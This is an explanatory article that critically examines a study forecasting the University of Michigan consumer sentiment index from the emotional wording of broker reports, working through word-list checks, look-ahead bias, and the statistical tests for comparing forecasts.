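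With only 226 months, some unrelated words will move together by chance. Random matrix theory, a branch of mathematics that physicists developed, gives the largest eigenvalue to expect from pure noise:

largest eigenvalue from noise = (1 + √(words / months))² = (1 + √(50 / 226))² = 2.162

For comparison, Nyman generated 10,000 sets of random numbers, and 99.9% of their eigenvalues were below 2.164. The largest eigenvalue for the anxiety list is 11.688, so its words clearly have something in common.

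He then defined two scores, clarity and consistency. Clarity is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is 50. For the anxiety list, clarity is 11.688 / 50, or 0.234, so the principal component accounts for 23.4% of the variation in the words. Consistency measures whether the words move in the same direction. It is the absolute value of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their absolute values. If four words have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the consistency is 1 / 2, or 0.5. If all four weights are positive, it is 1.

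| Word list | Largest eigenvalue | Clarity | Consistency | Correlation of the plain word count with the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 11.688 | 0.234 | 0.871 | 0.929 |
| Loughran-McDonald negative | 9.953 | 0.199 | 0.705 | 0.876 |
| Harvard negative | 10.509 | 0.210 | 0.271 | 0.666 |
| Excitement | 8.727 | 0.175 | 0.399 | 0.570 |
| Loughran-McDonald positive | 14.587 | 0.292 | 0.254 | 0.485 |
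| Harvard positive | 11.374 | 0.227 | 0.018 | 0.058 |

The anxiety list scores highest on consistency, and it scores higher than the other two negative lists on clarity. The last column, which is the most useful for a forecaster, shows that simply counting anxiety words, as the RSS formula does, comes close to the best single summary of how the use of those words varies.

The comparison with noise is weaker evidence than it looks. All six lists are far above 2.162, even the Harvard positive list, whose words move in opposite directions so evenly that its consistency is almost zero. The formula assumes that each month is independent of the one before, but words go in and out of fashion over years. Fifty unrelated words that each drifted slowly would also produce a large eigenvalue, because some of them would happen to drift together. Nyman warns about the same problem when discussing regressions.

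High scores also don't show that a list measures emotion. "Crisis", "recession" and "losses" have some of the largest weights on Loughran and McDonald's negative list because they became common when the economy shrank. A list of only such words might well beat the anxiety list on both scores, even though the group was trying to avoid that kind of list. Nyman acknowledges that moving together is necessary for a good list but not sufficient.

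He could hardly have run this test on the broker reports. With 50 words and 37 months, the formula gives (1 + √(50 / 37))², or about 4.7, so chance alone could produce much larger eigenvalues. The good results for the anxiety list therefore come from news, and it is unclear whether analysts use the words in the same way.

### The weak excitement list

A consistency of 0.399 means that about 70% of the total weight on the excitement list is in one direction and 30% in the other, compared with a split of about 94 to 6 on the anxiety list. "Excellent", "enjoys" and "superior" tend to become frequent together, while "boost", "win" and "lucrative" tend to become frequent when the first three are rare. Nyman also shuffled the months for one word at a time to see which words contributed to the principal component more than expected by chance. On the anxiety list, 40 of the 50 words did so in the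 common direction, compared with only 25 on the excitement list.

When the program adds up excitement words, some of their movements cancel out, so the total is a poor guide to any shared feeling. Subtracting the anxiety count from this noisy excitement count makes the index noisier than the anxiety count alone. This is a difficulty for conviction narrative theory, which relies on the balance between the two emotions. If the anxiety words alone forecast just as well, the test would support a simpler idea, that worried people spend less. Any study that uses the balance should also report the result for anxiety alone.

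Nyman suggests improving the excitement list by removing words that don't fit and perhaps borrowing some from Loughran and McDonald. There may be a cleaner signal to find, because the principal components of the two positive lists have a correlation of 0.802, compared with 0.646 for their plain word counts.

### Frequent words and random error

To reduce the influence of the most common words, a researcher can standardise each word's frequency by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical size of its swings. Averaging the standardised frequencies then gives a rare word such as "dread" as much influence as a common one such as "concerns".

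The average and standard deviation used to score a month must come only from data available by that month. Suppose "panic" appears 10, 14 and 12 times per million words in three quiet months and 40 times in the fourth, when a crisis begins. A researcher working in the third month would calculate an average of 12 and give that month a score of 0. A researcher who uses all four months gets an average of 19 and a standard deviation of about 14, so the third month scores −0.5. It looks calmer than usual because the calculation includes a crisis that had not yet happened. Nyman avoided this error by using an expanding window for both the average and the standard deviation.

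Standardising the anxiety words this way changed the anxiety series little, and its correlation with the plain count was 0.932. For excitement the correlation was 0.633, another sign that the excitement series depends on which words happen to dominate it. The method would work badly on the broker archive, because the averages for the first year would rest on at most twelve months of data.

Nyman used a bootstrap to test how much the choice of words matters. He drew words at random from a list, allowing repeats, until he had a new list of the same length, then recalculated the series. He repeated this many times and compared the results with the original. The anxiety series was more robust than the excitement series, standardised words gave steadier results than plain counts, and full lists seemed steadier than the 50 most frequent words.

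For broker reports, drawing the documents at random is more important. Suppose the scores of individual reports typically differ from the monthly average by 3 per 10,000 characters. With 111 reports of equal weight, the monthly average has a typical error of 3 / √111, or about 0.28, and the change between two months has a typical error of about 0.40. A researcher could then be reasonably confident only about changes larger than 0.8. The true error is probably greater, because long reports count for more and reports from the same bank tend to share a view. Drawing whole brokers at random, instead of single reports, would account for the shared views.

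### Filters that use the future

After testing the words, Nyman could have built a cleaner index from only those that moved together. He kept the full lists for his forecasts, including the excitement words he had just shown to be unreliable, because his test had used the whole archive up to October 2014. A filtered index for 2005 would have depended on how people used words over the next nine years. A forecast test with that index would have suffered from look-ahead bias, the error of using later information in a forecast presented as made earlier.

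The bias would have been milder than if he had picked the words that best predicted the Michigan index, since his test of the words used no economic data. But hindsight could still have helped his index. "Toxic", for example, is among the anxiety words that passed his test. It became a common description of bad mortgage assets during the financial crisis, but a forecaster in 2005 would have had no reason to single it out. Even the full lists involve some hindsight, because the group compiled them after the crisis. This matters for an index that goes back to 1996, but much less for forecasts of 2012 and 2013.

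Filters for documents and passages can leak future information in the same way, as the choice of "property" shows. A correction that subtracts each broker's average score can also do this if the average includes later months. Removing disclaimers is safer, because a researcher can recognise legal text without knowing what happened to the economy. But a language model used to identify disclaimers may have learned about later events in training.

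The proper method is to choose the filter on early data and test it on later data. Kim and Lim do this for a setting in their statistical model. They fit the model on 24 months of reports, choose the setting that works best over the next 12, refit on all 36 months and then forecast the following quarter, using only outcomes known before that quarter began. Nyman leaves this kind of calibration to future research. The broker archive was too short for calibration on that scale, because choosing the filter would have used 36 of its 37 months.

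## Did the broker index beat Wall Street economists?

Nyman and Ormerod's test covers the 15 months from May 2012 to July 2013. Forecasts from the broker index got the direction right in 12 of those months, while the consensus from Reuters' polls of economists got it right in 7. The broker forecasts also missed the actual figures by less, typically by about 2.9 points against 4.0 for the consensus.

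### The target

Nyman and Ormerod forecast the change from the previous month's final Michigan reading to the current month's preliminary one. They didn't forecast the final reading because it is easy to predict once the preliminary one is out. In May 2012, for example, the preliminary reading was 77.8, and the consensus forecast for the final reading was also 77.8, according to Calculated Risk's *Consumer Sentiment increases in May to 79.3* (2012).

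That forecast was 1.5 points too low, but repeating the preliminary figure usually works well, since the preliminary and final readings have a correlation of 0.966. That correlation is between levels, which rise and fall together over the years. If both readings are measured as changes from the previous month's final reading, the correlation is 0.905, so the preliminary figure accounts for about 82% (0.905 squared) of the variation in the month's eventual change.

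The readings are so close partly because they use some of the same interviews. In 2007, when the survey was still done by telephone, the preliminary reading used about 300 households and the final one about 500, according to FloorDaily's *Consumer Sentiment Rises in May* (2007). If the first 300 households stayed in the sample, they supplied about 60% of the final answers.

Economists have no such help when they forecast the preliminary reading. For May 2012 their consensus forecast was 76.2, a slight fall from April's 76.4, according to Fox Business' *Consumer Sentiment Hits Highest Level Since January '08*. The sentiment index rose to 77.8, so economists got the direction wrong in the first month of the test.

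### One forecast, step by step

To forecast May 2012, Nyman and Ormerod subtracted March's broker index from April's. April's final Michigan reading was out by the end of that month, so the forecast would have been ready about a week and a half early.

Economists generally answer a poll later than that. Bloomberg collects their estimates in the final week before a release, according to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If Reuters' polls had similar timing, the economists had several days of news that the broker index could not include, which makes their poor record more surprising.

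The next step was to turn the change in the broker index into a forecast of the Michigan index. Nyman and Ormerod ran a regression on the 21 months from August 2010 to April 2012. Nyman and colleagues print the result in their 2014 workshop paper:

change in Michigan index = −0.877 + 0.681 × change in broker index

The slope of 0.681 has a standard error of 0.261, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate. The slope is positive, as conviction narrative theory predicts. When brokers became more excited or less anxious, consumer confidence tended to rise the next month. With an intercept of −0.877, the equation gives a fall of almost a point when the brokers' tone doesn't change, but the intercept's standard error is 0.766, so its true value could easily be zero.

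Suppose the broker index rose by 3 in April. The figure is invented but realistic, since the published standard errors imply that the monthly changes had a standard deviation of about 3. The forecast is then

−0.877 + 0.681 × 3 = +1.17

Adding this to April's final reading of 76.4 gives about 77.6 for May. The equation gives an increase only if the broker index rises by at least 1.3.

A change of 3 can't be in emotion words per character, because those scores are tiny fractions. Nyman and Ormerod must have multiplied the index by a large number. This doesn't affect the forecasts, because the regression slope would shrink by the same factor.

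The equation fits the first 21 months only loosely. Its adjusted R-squared is 0.225, so it accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation in the Michigan changes, after a small deduction for the number of coefficients. The actual changes typically differed from the fitted ones by about 3.5 points, three times the rise of 1.17 points forecast in the example. If these errors follow a bell curve, that forecast implies only about a 63% chance that the index will rise.

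### The fifteen forecasts

Nyman and Ormerod repeated the procedure every month with an expanding window. The May 2012 forecast used 21 months of data, and the last one, for July 2013, used 35. After the test, they also estimated the equation on all 36 months. The slope was 0.788, with a standard error of 0.170, and the intercept was −0.787. An index change of +3 would now give +1.58 instead of +1.17. The relationship therefore persisted, and even strengthened slightly, as new months were added.

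To score the forecasts, they then regressed the actual changes on the forecast changes, and did the same for the consensus. The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Broker index | Reuters consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0.486 | 0.114 |
| Slope | 1.219 (0.323) | 1.972 (1.178) |
| Intercept | 0.347 (0.852) | −1.293 (1.084) |

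Nyman writes in his thesis that the broker forecasts explain more than four times as much of the variation as the consensus does. This is true of the adjusted figures, but the adjustment lowers a weak result proportionally more than a strong one. Without it, the broker forecasts explain about 52% of the variation and the consensus about 18%, a ratio of roughly three to one.

R-squared also overstates the accuracy of both sets of forecasts, because the scoring regression rescales them with hindsight. A forecaster in 2012 had to use the forecasts as they were. Nyman and Ormerod don't report the typical miss, but a reader can work it out from their regressions. The broker regression has a residual standard error of 3.081 with 13 degrees of freedom, so its squared errors add up to 13 × 3.081², or about 123. Undoing the rescaling adds about 5. The typical miss is therefore √(128 / 15), or 2.9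 points. The same calculation for the consensus gives √(241 / 15), or 4.0 points. The economists barely improved on a forecast of no change every month, which would have missed by about 4.2 points.

The economists also tended to predict very small changes. The regressions imply that their predicted changes had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the broker forecasts and 4.3 for the actual changes. Predicting small changes makes sense for a forecaster who knows little about what is coming, and a consensus predicts smaller changes than its members do because their bolder guesses partly cancel out. But counting correct directions is a harsh test of such small predictions. The consensus for May 2012 was only 0.2 points below April's reading. If it had been 0.3 points higher, the economists would have scored 8 of 15, although their forecast would have been hardly any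 better.

Comparing the size of the misses is therefore fairer than counting correct directions, and the broker index did better on that measure too. Its typical miss was 2.9 points, about a quarter smaller than the consensus's. That is a useful improvement, but the miss is still large for an index that typically moved by 4.3 points.

### Are the forecasts unbiased?

Nyman and Ormerod call the broker forecasts unbiased. In the scoring regression, unbiased forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so the changes that follow forecasts of +2 average +2. The estimated intercept is 0.347 and the estimated slope is 1.219, so the changes that follow forecasts of +2 would average about +2.8. Both estimates are less than one standard error from the unbiased values, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

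The consensus also passes this test. Its intercept of −1.293 is about 1.2 standard errors from 0, and its slope of 1.972 is about 0.8 standard errors from 1. Both gaps are below the usual threshold of about two standard errors, so neither value differs significantly from the ideal. With only 15 months of data, though, the test can detect only a severe bias. The two slopes differ more clearly in their distance from zero, the value expected for a worthless forecast. The broker slope is 3.8 standard errors above zero, and the consensus slope is 1.7.

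The broker index did better in the test than in the months used to estimate the equation. Forecasts usually do worse on new data, because a regression fits some of the chance variation in the data used to estimate it. The adjusted R-squared was 0.225 in the first 21 months and 0.486 in the 15 test months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the second comes from the scoring regression, but the gap is a reason to expect less from the index in future. The adjusted R-squared for all 36 months, 0.369, is probably a better guide to the strength of the relationship, though it also comes from an equation fitted to the same months.

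### Two to four months ahead

A forecast that arrives less than two weeks early is useful to traders but not to a company planning next year's production, so Nyman and Ormerod also tried longer horizons. For example, they used the index at the end of April 2012 to forecast the change from April's final reading to the preliminary readings for June, July and August. They again made 15 forecasts at each horizon.

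| Months ahead | Right direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 15 |
| 2 | 11 of 15 |
| 3 | 8 of 15 |
| 4 | 7 of 15 |

The two-month result looks almost as good as the one-month result, but the two periods overlap. The change from April to June includes the change in May, which the index had already predicted fairly well. If confidence jumps in May and doesn't change in June, one good forecast counts as a success at both horizons.

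At four months the score is 7 of 15, the same as the consensus score at one month. Nyman and Ormerod describe the consensus result as "no better than a purely random guess", yet they write in their abstract that their approach "retains significant predictive power" four months ahead. The same score can't support both statements. A forecast that gets the large changes right and the small ones wrong could be better than its count of correct directions suggests. But Nyman and Ormerod report no regression for the longer horizons, only the counts and, in the workshop paper, some charts. The published results support predictive power at one month ahead and perhaps two.

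The longer forecasts also need more care with dates. At the end of April 2012, the latest four-month change anyone could have known ran from December's final reading to April's preliminary reading. An equation that used only the data available at the time would have had 18 months of data to start with, instead of 21. Nyman and Ormerod don't explain how they estimated these equations, so readers can't check whether they kept to that limit.

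### The defence against data mining

Data mining, in the bad sense, means trying predictors until one happens to fit. Forecasters with hundreds of possible predictors often use a statistical procedure to choose among them, and Nyman and colleagues cite a review that compares 21 such procedures. Nyman and Ormerod had far more emotion words than months of data, so they used conviction narrative theory to choose among the words instead.

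The group had already used the two word lists to study other texts, so nobody had picked the words to fit the Michigan index. Nyman and Ormerod also ran the text analysis only once. They concede that trying other versions of the lists would almost certainly have improved the results, but only with hindsight. A researcher without a theory could have explained a negative slope just as easily, perhaps by arguing that brokers get excited when households are about to lose confidence.

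They were equally strict about the equation, which has one predictor, one lag and no other variables. They argue that economists often adjust an equation until it passes the standard statistical checks, after which the checks no longer mean much. Their equation passed without adjustment. The Durbin-Watson statistic, for example, was 1.92 for the first equation. A value of 2 means that one month's error doesn't help predict the next month's.

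This is a good defence of the words and the equation, better than most studies of the time could offer, but it covers less of what happened before the regression. Nyman and Ormerod divided by characters, although they normally divide by words or documents, and they chose when the test period would start and which archive to match with which indicator. In his thesis a year later, Nyman tested three archives against two indicators, the Michigan index and a measure of expected stock market volatility. The link from broker reports to the Michigan index was by far the strongest of the six. If the group had looked at several of these pairs before writing the 2014 paper, the published result would look better than it should. They don't mention having done so, but they don't rule it out either, because their statement that they ran the text analysis only once applies to the broker archive.

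### Has anyone repeated the test?

The Michigan result also appears in Nyman's thesis and in the 2017 draft by Nyman and colleagues. Both use the same archive and 15 forecasts, so they aren't independent replications. Nobody appears to have published the same test on newer broker reports.

In the 2017 draft, monthly changes in the broker index have a correlation of 0.66 with the next month's change in the Michigan index, but only 0.17 with the change in the same month. Such a lead would be useful for forecasting, but it is hard to explain. If analysts and households were reacting to the same news, some of the link should appear in the same month. Monthly changes in an index of Reuters' London news have a correlation of 0.53 with those in the broker index, but only 0.14 with the next month's change in the Michigan index. Brokers may pick up something that London journalists miss, or the three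 years of the archive may have been unusual, and only a test on newer reports could settle which.

*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* uses 1.2 million analysts' reports from 2000 to 2023, taken from a commercial database. It predicts share returns, not consumer confidence, so it can't confirm or refute the Michigan result. Repeating the Michigan test would require reports about whole economies, like those in the original archive.

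More recent work suggests that economists' consensus forecasts are usually much harder to beat than they were in 2012 and 2013. Zhao and colleagues had four language models forecast 16 US indicators before their release, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. The indicators did not include the Michigan index. The best model, GPT-5, only tied with Bloomberg's consensus on a score that gives more weight to the indicators that move share prices most. Newer models may do better, and the consensus may be easier to beat on the Michigan index than on inflation or employment, which economists study more closely.

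The target has also changed since 2013. The preliminary reading now uses about 420 interviews instead of about 300, which by itself would reduce its random sampling error by around 15%. No forecaster can predict sampling error, so the larger sample might make a new test slightly easier. The test would also have to allow for the survey's move to the web in 2024.

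## Could fifteen forecasts be luck, and what would a stronger test need?

A forecaster who tossed a coin every month would get 12 or more of 15 directions right about once in 57 attempts. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the broker index's score of 12, but the possibility isn't remote. It is much less certain that the index was better than the economists, who scored 7 in the same months, or that it contained any information that share prices didn't.

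### Twelve out of fifteen

Fifteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely ways. Of these, 455 have 12 heads, 105 have 13, 15 have 14 and one has 15. That makes 576, so the probability of at least 12 heads is 576 / 32,768, or 1.8%. This is below the usual limit of 5%, but with a score of 11 the probability would have been 5.9%. A single month can therefore decide the result, and July 2013 was close, with the preliminary reading only 0.2 points below June's final one.

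The score also leaves the true hit rate, the share of months the index would get right in the long run, very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52%, which would make the index almost useless, to 96%, which would be extraordinary. If the true rate were 52%, the index would have a 2.5% chance of scoring 12 or more. If it were 96%, the index would have the same chance of scoring 12 or fewer.

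Short tests also tend to exaggerate an index's accuracy. Suppose the true hit rate is 60%, which would be useful to a trader. The index would still need to get 12 out of 15 directions right to pass, which would happen only 9% of the time. Whenever it did pass, its measured hit rate would be at least 80%. If researchers mostly publish tests that pass, the published hit rates will be inflated.

Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and usually aim for 80%. To tell a hit rate of 60% from one of 50% with that power, a researcher needs

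months = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 152

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a worthless index to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The test would need about 150 months, or twelve and a half years, four times the length of the whole broker archive.

### Was the index better than the economists?

A method can do better than a coin toss without doing better than the consensus. Because both methods forecast the same 15 months, they should be compared with a paired test, such as McNemar's. It uses only the months in which one method was right and the other wrong, and tests whether those months favour one method more than coin tosses would.

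Nyman and Ormerod don't list which months each method got right. The index was wrong in three months, so the economists alone were right in zero, one, two or three months, which gives four possible cases. The p-value in the table is the probability that the months when only one method was right would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good.

| Months only the index got right | Months only the economists got right | p-value |
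|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

In the top row, the chance that all five tosses favour the same method is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Deciding beforehand to test only whether the index was better would halve them, but only the top row would then pass. So the headline comparison of 12 against 7 doesn't establish that the index beat the economists.

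Comparing two forecasting methods takes more data than testing one against a coin flip. If one method is right 60% of the time, the other is right 50% of the time, and their successes are unrelated, a researcher needs about 300 months of forecasts for the same statistical power. Comparing the sizes of the forecast errors is more efficient because it uses more of the information in each month.

### Simpler forecasts

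The broker index got 12 of the 15 months right, while always predicting a fall in the Michigan index would have got 8 right and the economists got 7. This comparison matters because if the Michigan index had risen in 12 of the months, always predicting a rise would have matched the broker index. Nyman and Ormerod don't report how often it rose or fell, but readers can work it out from the readings in MetaTrader's *University of Michigan United States Consumer Sentiment*. The preliminary reading was above the previous month's final one in 7 of the 15 months and below it in 8.

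Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, developed a test of direction that takes the base rate into account. It compares the actual hit rate with the rate to expect if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated:

expected hit rate = y × x + (1 − y) × (1 − x)

Here y is the share of months in which the index rose, and x is the share in which the forecaster predicted a rise. If the index rises in 80% of months and a forecaster with no skill predicts a rise in 90%, the expected hit rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

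For the broker forecasts, y is 7/15. The value of x depends on which three forecasts were wrong, but the expected hit rate is always between 49% and 52%. The test statistic is close to √T × r, where T is the number of months and r is the correlation between actual and predicted rises, each coded as 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise. With 12 of 15 correct, r must be between 0.60 and 0.66, so the statistic is between 2.3 and 2.6, above the threshold of 1.645. That threshold assumes a large sample, but an exact calculation for 15 months gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04. The result is therefore still significant at the 5% level after correcting for base rates, though the evidence is weaker than the statistic suggests.

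Forecasters usually judge the size of their errors against those of a forecast of no change. They measure the typical error by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The squared monthly changes in the published readings add up to 290.4, so the no-change forecast has a root mean squared error of √(290.4 / 15), or 4.4 points. Nyman and Ormerod's regressions imply about 4.2, so their data probably differ from the published readings in at least one month. The University of Michigan's *Payroll tax hike narrows January gains in consumer confidence* (2013) gives the same final readings for December 2012 and January 2013 as MetaTrader, which lends some support to the published readings.

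Dividing a new method's error by a benchmark's gives a ratio that is easy to compare between studies. The broker forecasts missed by 2.9 points, which is 0.66 or 0.70 times the error of a no-change forecast, depending on the data, and about 0.73 times the error of the consensus. These are large gains for economic forecasting, but we can't tell from the ratios alone whether they came from skill or from two or three lucky months.

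A somewhat better benchmark is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. A crude version predicts that the Michigan index will keep moving in the direction of last month's change between final readings. This rule and its opposite would each have been right in 7 of the 14 months from June 2012. Nyman and Ormerod should have reported benchmarks like these, which would probably have helped their case.

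### Share prices and other news

The lack of controls is a more serious gap. By the end of April 2012, a forecaster knew how share and petrol prices had moved that month and what the unemployment rate had been in March. Both analysts and households may have reacted to this news.

Suppose a 1% fall in share prices lowers the broker index by 0.7 and the next Michigan reading by 0.5 points, and that analysts' wording has no other connection with households. A regression on the broker index alone could then give a slope of up to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. That is close to the slopes in the published equations, although here the wording adds nothing. To find out whether this is what happened, a researcher would estimate

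change in Michigan index = a + b × change in broker index + c × change in share prices + d × change in petrol prices + e × last month's change in Michigan index

In the invented example, b would drop to about zero once share prices were added to the equation. If b stayed clearly positive in the real data, the wording would contain information that the other variables lacked.

The first forecast in the 2012 test used only 21 months of data, which is very little for an equation with five coefficients. A researcher with such a short archive could add one control at a time, beginning with share prices because they are available daily and nobody revises them. This wouldn't require any new broker reports, since the 37 monthly values of the index would be enough.

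### Forecasts that overlap

A test of forecasts several months ahead contains less information than the number of forecasts suggests. The change from April to August and the change from May to September share most of their months, so a single jump in confidence during July affects both.

MetaTrader's readings include 15 four-month changes starting from the final readings for April 2012 to June 2013. In order, these are two falls, three rises, four falls, four rises and two falls, which makes five runs. The 15 one-month changes form eight runs, about as many as coin tosses would. A forecaster who is right about one four-month change has a good chance of being right about the next by repeating the forecast. The 18 months from April 2012 to October 2013 contain only four separate four-month periods.

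The loss is greatest when the forecasts also change slowly. Nyman and Ormerod found no significant link between one month's change in the broker index and the next, so their 15 longer forecasts probably provide more evidence than four independent ones would. They still provide less than 15 independent forecasts would if the equation has a strongly negative intercept, which pulls every forecast towards a fall. Always predicting a fall over four months would have been right 8 times out of 15, while the broker index was right 7 times.

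Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, found that standard tests of direction give far too many false positives when they ignore a strong tendency for outcomes to come in runs. They propose adding past values of both forecasts and outcomes to the regression. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, showed that coefficients estimated from overlapping periods can be more biased than those from separate periods, despite the larger number of observations.

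### Testing the size of the misses

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate in 1995. For each month, the researcher squares both errors and subtracts one from the other:

d = (error of forecast 1)² − (error of forecast 2)²

If the forecasts are equally good, d should average about zero. The test divides the average of d by its standard error. The test still works if both forecasts tend to miss in the same months, because d compares them within each month.

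For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, give a corrected version, which two of them had helped to develop:

statistic = √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) / T) × (average of d) / ω

T is the number of forecasts, h is how many months ahead they are made, and ω measures how much d varies. For one-month forecasts, ω is the standard deviation of d, and the expression under the root is T − 1.

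With the consensus as forecast 1 and the broker index as forecast 2, the average of d is about 7.5. The statistic has to exceed 2.145 for 15 forecasts, so the gap is significant only if the standard deviation of d is below √14 × 7.5 / 2.145, or about 13. That is possible, but far from certain. The squared error of the no-change forecast ranged from 0.04 in July 2013 to 67 in December 2012, with a standard deviation of about 21, so the result would depend on how the two methods did in a few months with large moves. Nyman and Ormerod plotted their forecasts but didn't print the numbers. A table of 30 figures would have let readers run the test.

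At longer horizons, ω must also reflect the links between overlapping errors:

ω² = variance of d + 2 × (sum of the covariances of d with its previous h − 1 values)

In a short sample, the estimated covariances can be so negative that ω² falls below zero, and the test can't be computed. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts made six months ahead, and more than 40% with eight such forecasts. They recommend a test by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone whose variance estimate cannot be negative.

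### Adding the words to an existing model

An autoregression with the broker index and one without it are nested models, because they are identical when the index's coefficient is zero. The Diebold-Mariano test is biased against the larger model here. Even if the index is worthless, its estimated coefficient won't be exactly zero and will add a little noise to the forecasts. A tie in accuracy is therefore mild evidence in favour of the index.

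Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. For each month they calculate

f = (y − s)² − [(y − l)² − (s − l)²]

where y is the actual change, s is the smaller model's forecast and l is the larger model's. Suppose confidence rises by 3 points, the smaller model predicts no change and the larger one predicts a rise of 1. The squared errors are 9 and 4, a difference of 5. The correction adds back (0 − 1)², so f is 6. The researcher averages f over all months and divides by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

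The correction makes a large difference. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were worthless, and each version of the test should have raised a false alarm 10% of the time. The corrected test typically did so 8% of the time, and the uncorrected one less than 1%. A test that raises so few false alarms will also miss many useful predictors.

When the smaller model always predicts no change, s is 0 and f simplifies to 2 × y × l. The test is then whether the product of the forecast and the outcome is positive on average. For the broker index, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.72, and the statistic is roughly √15 times that, or about 2.8. This is decent evidence that the index has some predictive value, though 15 forecasts are few for a test that relies on large-sample theory.

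Researchers can't always tell whether two models are nested. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, developed a version of the Diebold-Mariano test that works either way because it adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the statistic.

### Does the consensus already contain the signal?

An index can be less accurate than the consensus and still be useful. Suppose the consensus typically misses by 4 points and an index by 5, and their errors are unrelated. A weighted average with 61% on the consensus and 39% on the index would typically miss by 3.1 points.

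Statisticians say that one forecast encompasses another if the best combination of the two gives the other no weight. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, showed that the usual regression test of this idea is unreliable when the errors don't follow a bell curve. Their alternative follows the logic of Diebold and Mariano. If e₁ is the error of the consensus and e₂ the error of the index, the best weight on the index is

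weight = (average of e₁² − average of e₁e₂) / (average of e₁² + average of e₂² − 2 × average of e₁e₂)

The consensus encompasses the index if this weight is zero. The test therefore checks whether e₁ × (e₁ − e₂) averages more than zero.

For the 15 months of the broker test, the average of e₁² is about 16 and the average of e₂² about 8.4. The average of e₁e₂ depends on how closely the two sets of errors moved together, which Nyman and Ormerod don't report. Both methods predicted much smaller changes than the actual ones, so they must have missed many of the same surprises. If the correlation was 0.7, the average of e₁e₂ is about 0.7 × 4.0 × 2.9, or 8.1, and the best weight on the index is 7.9 / 8.2, or 0.96. If the correlation was 0.6, the best weight is still 0.86. With hindsight, a forecaster should have almost ignored the economists in these months. This result favours the index more than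 the count of correct directions does, but a weight estimated from 15 months could change greatly in the next 15.

Encompassing tests also work well for nested models. Clark and McCracken (2000), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, compared several tests in simulations and found that their new encompassing test had the most power. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) extends the approach to forecasts several periods ahead.

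### Data as first published

Statistical agencies revise many of their figures. Suppose an agency first reports growth of 1.0% for a quarter and raises it to 2.5% a year later. A researcher who tests a forecast of the following quarter with today's figures will use the 2.5%, which nobody knew at the time. To avoid this look-ahead bias, researchers use vintages, which are copies of a data series as it stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps vintages in an archive called ALFRED.

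The broker test largely avoids the problem, because its target is the preliminary Michigan reading as first published and its only predictor is the text of old reports. It would arise if a researcher added controls such as employment or industrial production.

Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022) ran a much larger test in *Forecasting with Economic News*. They scored the tone of passages on six economic topics in 6.6 million articles from six American newspapers. They forecast US GDP, industrial production, employment and consumer prices from 2002 to 2019, using the data vintage available on the day of each forecast. Their benchmark combined each indicator's own past with three published indices of economic and financial conditions, one of which summarises 85 monthly series.

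Barbaglia and colleagues point out that two of those three indices didn't exist in 2002. The test therefore doesn't perfectly reconstruct what a forecaster could have done at the time. But the benchmark also includes the indices, which gives it information that real forecasters didn't have and probably makes it harder for the news to add anything.

### Counting the trials

A p-value of 0.02 means little if it is the lowest of 50. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of trials. Nyman's thesis has six pairs of archive and indicator. If the group had chosen the best of these for its 2014 paper, the coin-toss probability of 1.8% would become about 11%, and the result would no longer be significant.

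The regression results are more robust because they use the size of the changes. The p-value for the 15 broker forecasts is 0.0023, and multiplying it by six to correct for six trials raises it only to 0.014. It would take 22 trials to push it above 0.05. The p-value for the equation fitted to all 36 months is 0.00005, which would stay below 0.05 after correcting for several hundred trials. Hidden choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship, though they could have made it look stronger. Correcting for the number of trials cannot rule out that share prices explain the relationship.

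Multiplying every p-value by the number of trials is harsh when a researcher expects several real effects. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule that limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher accepts. The researcher sorts the S p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position j by S / j. With 25 trials and smallest p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, the corrected values are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.25.

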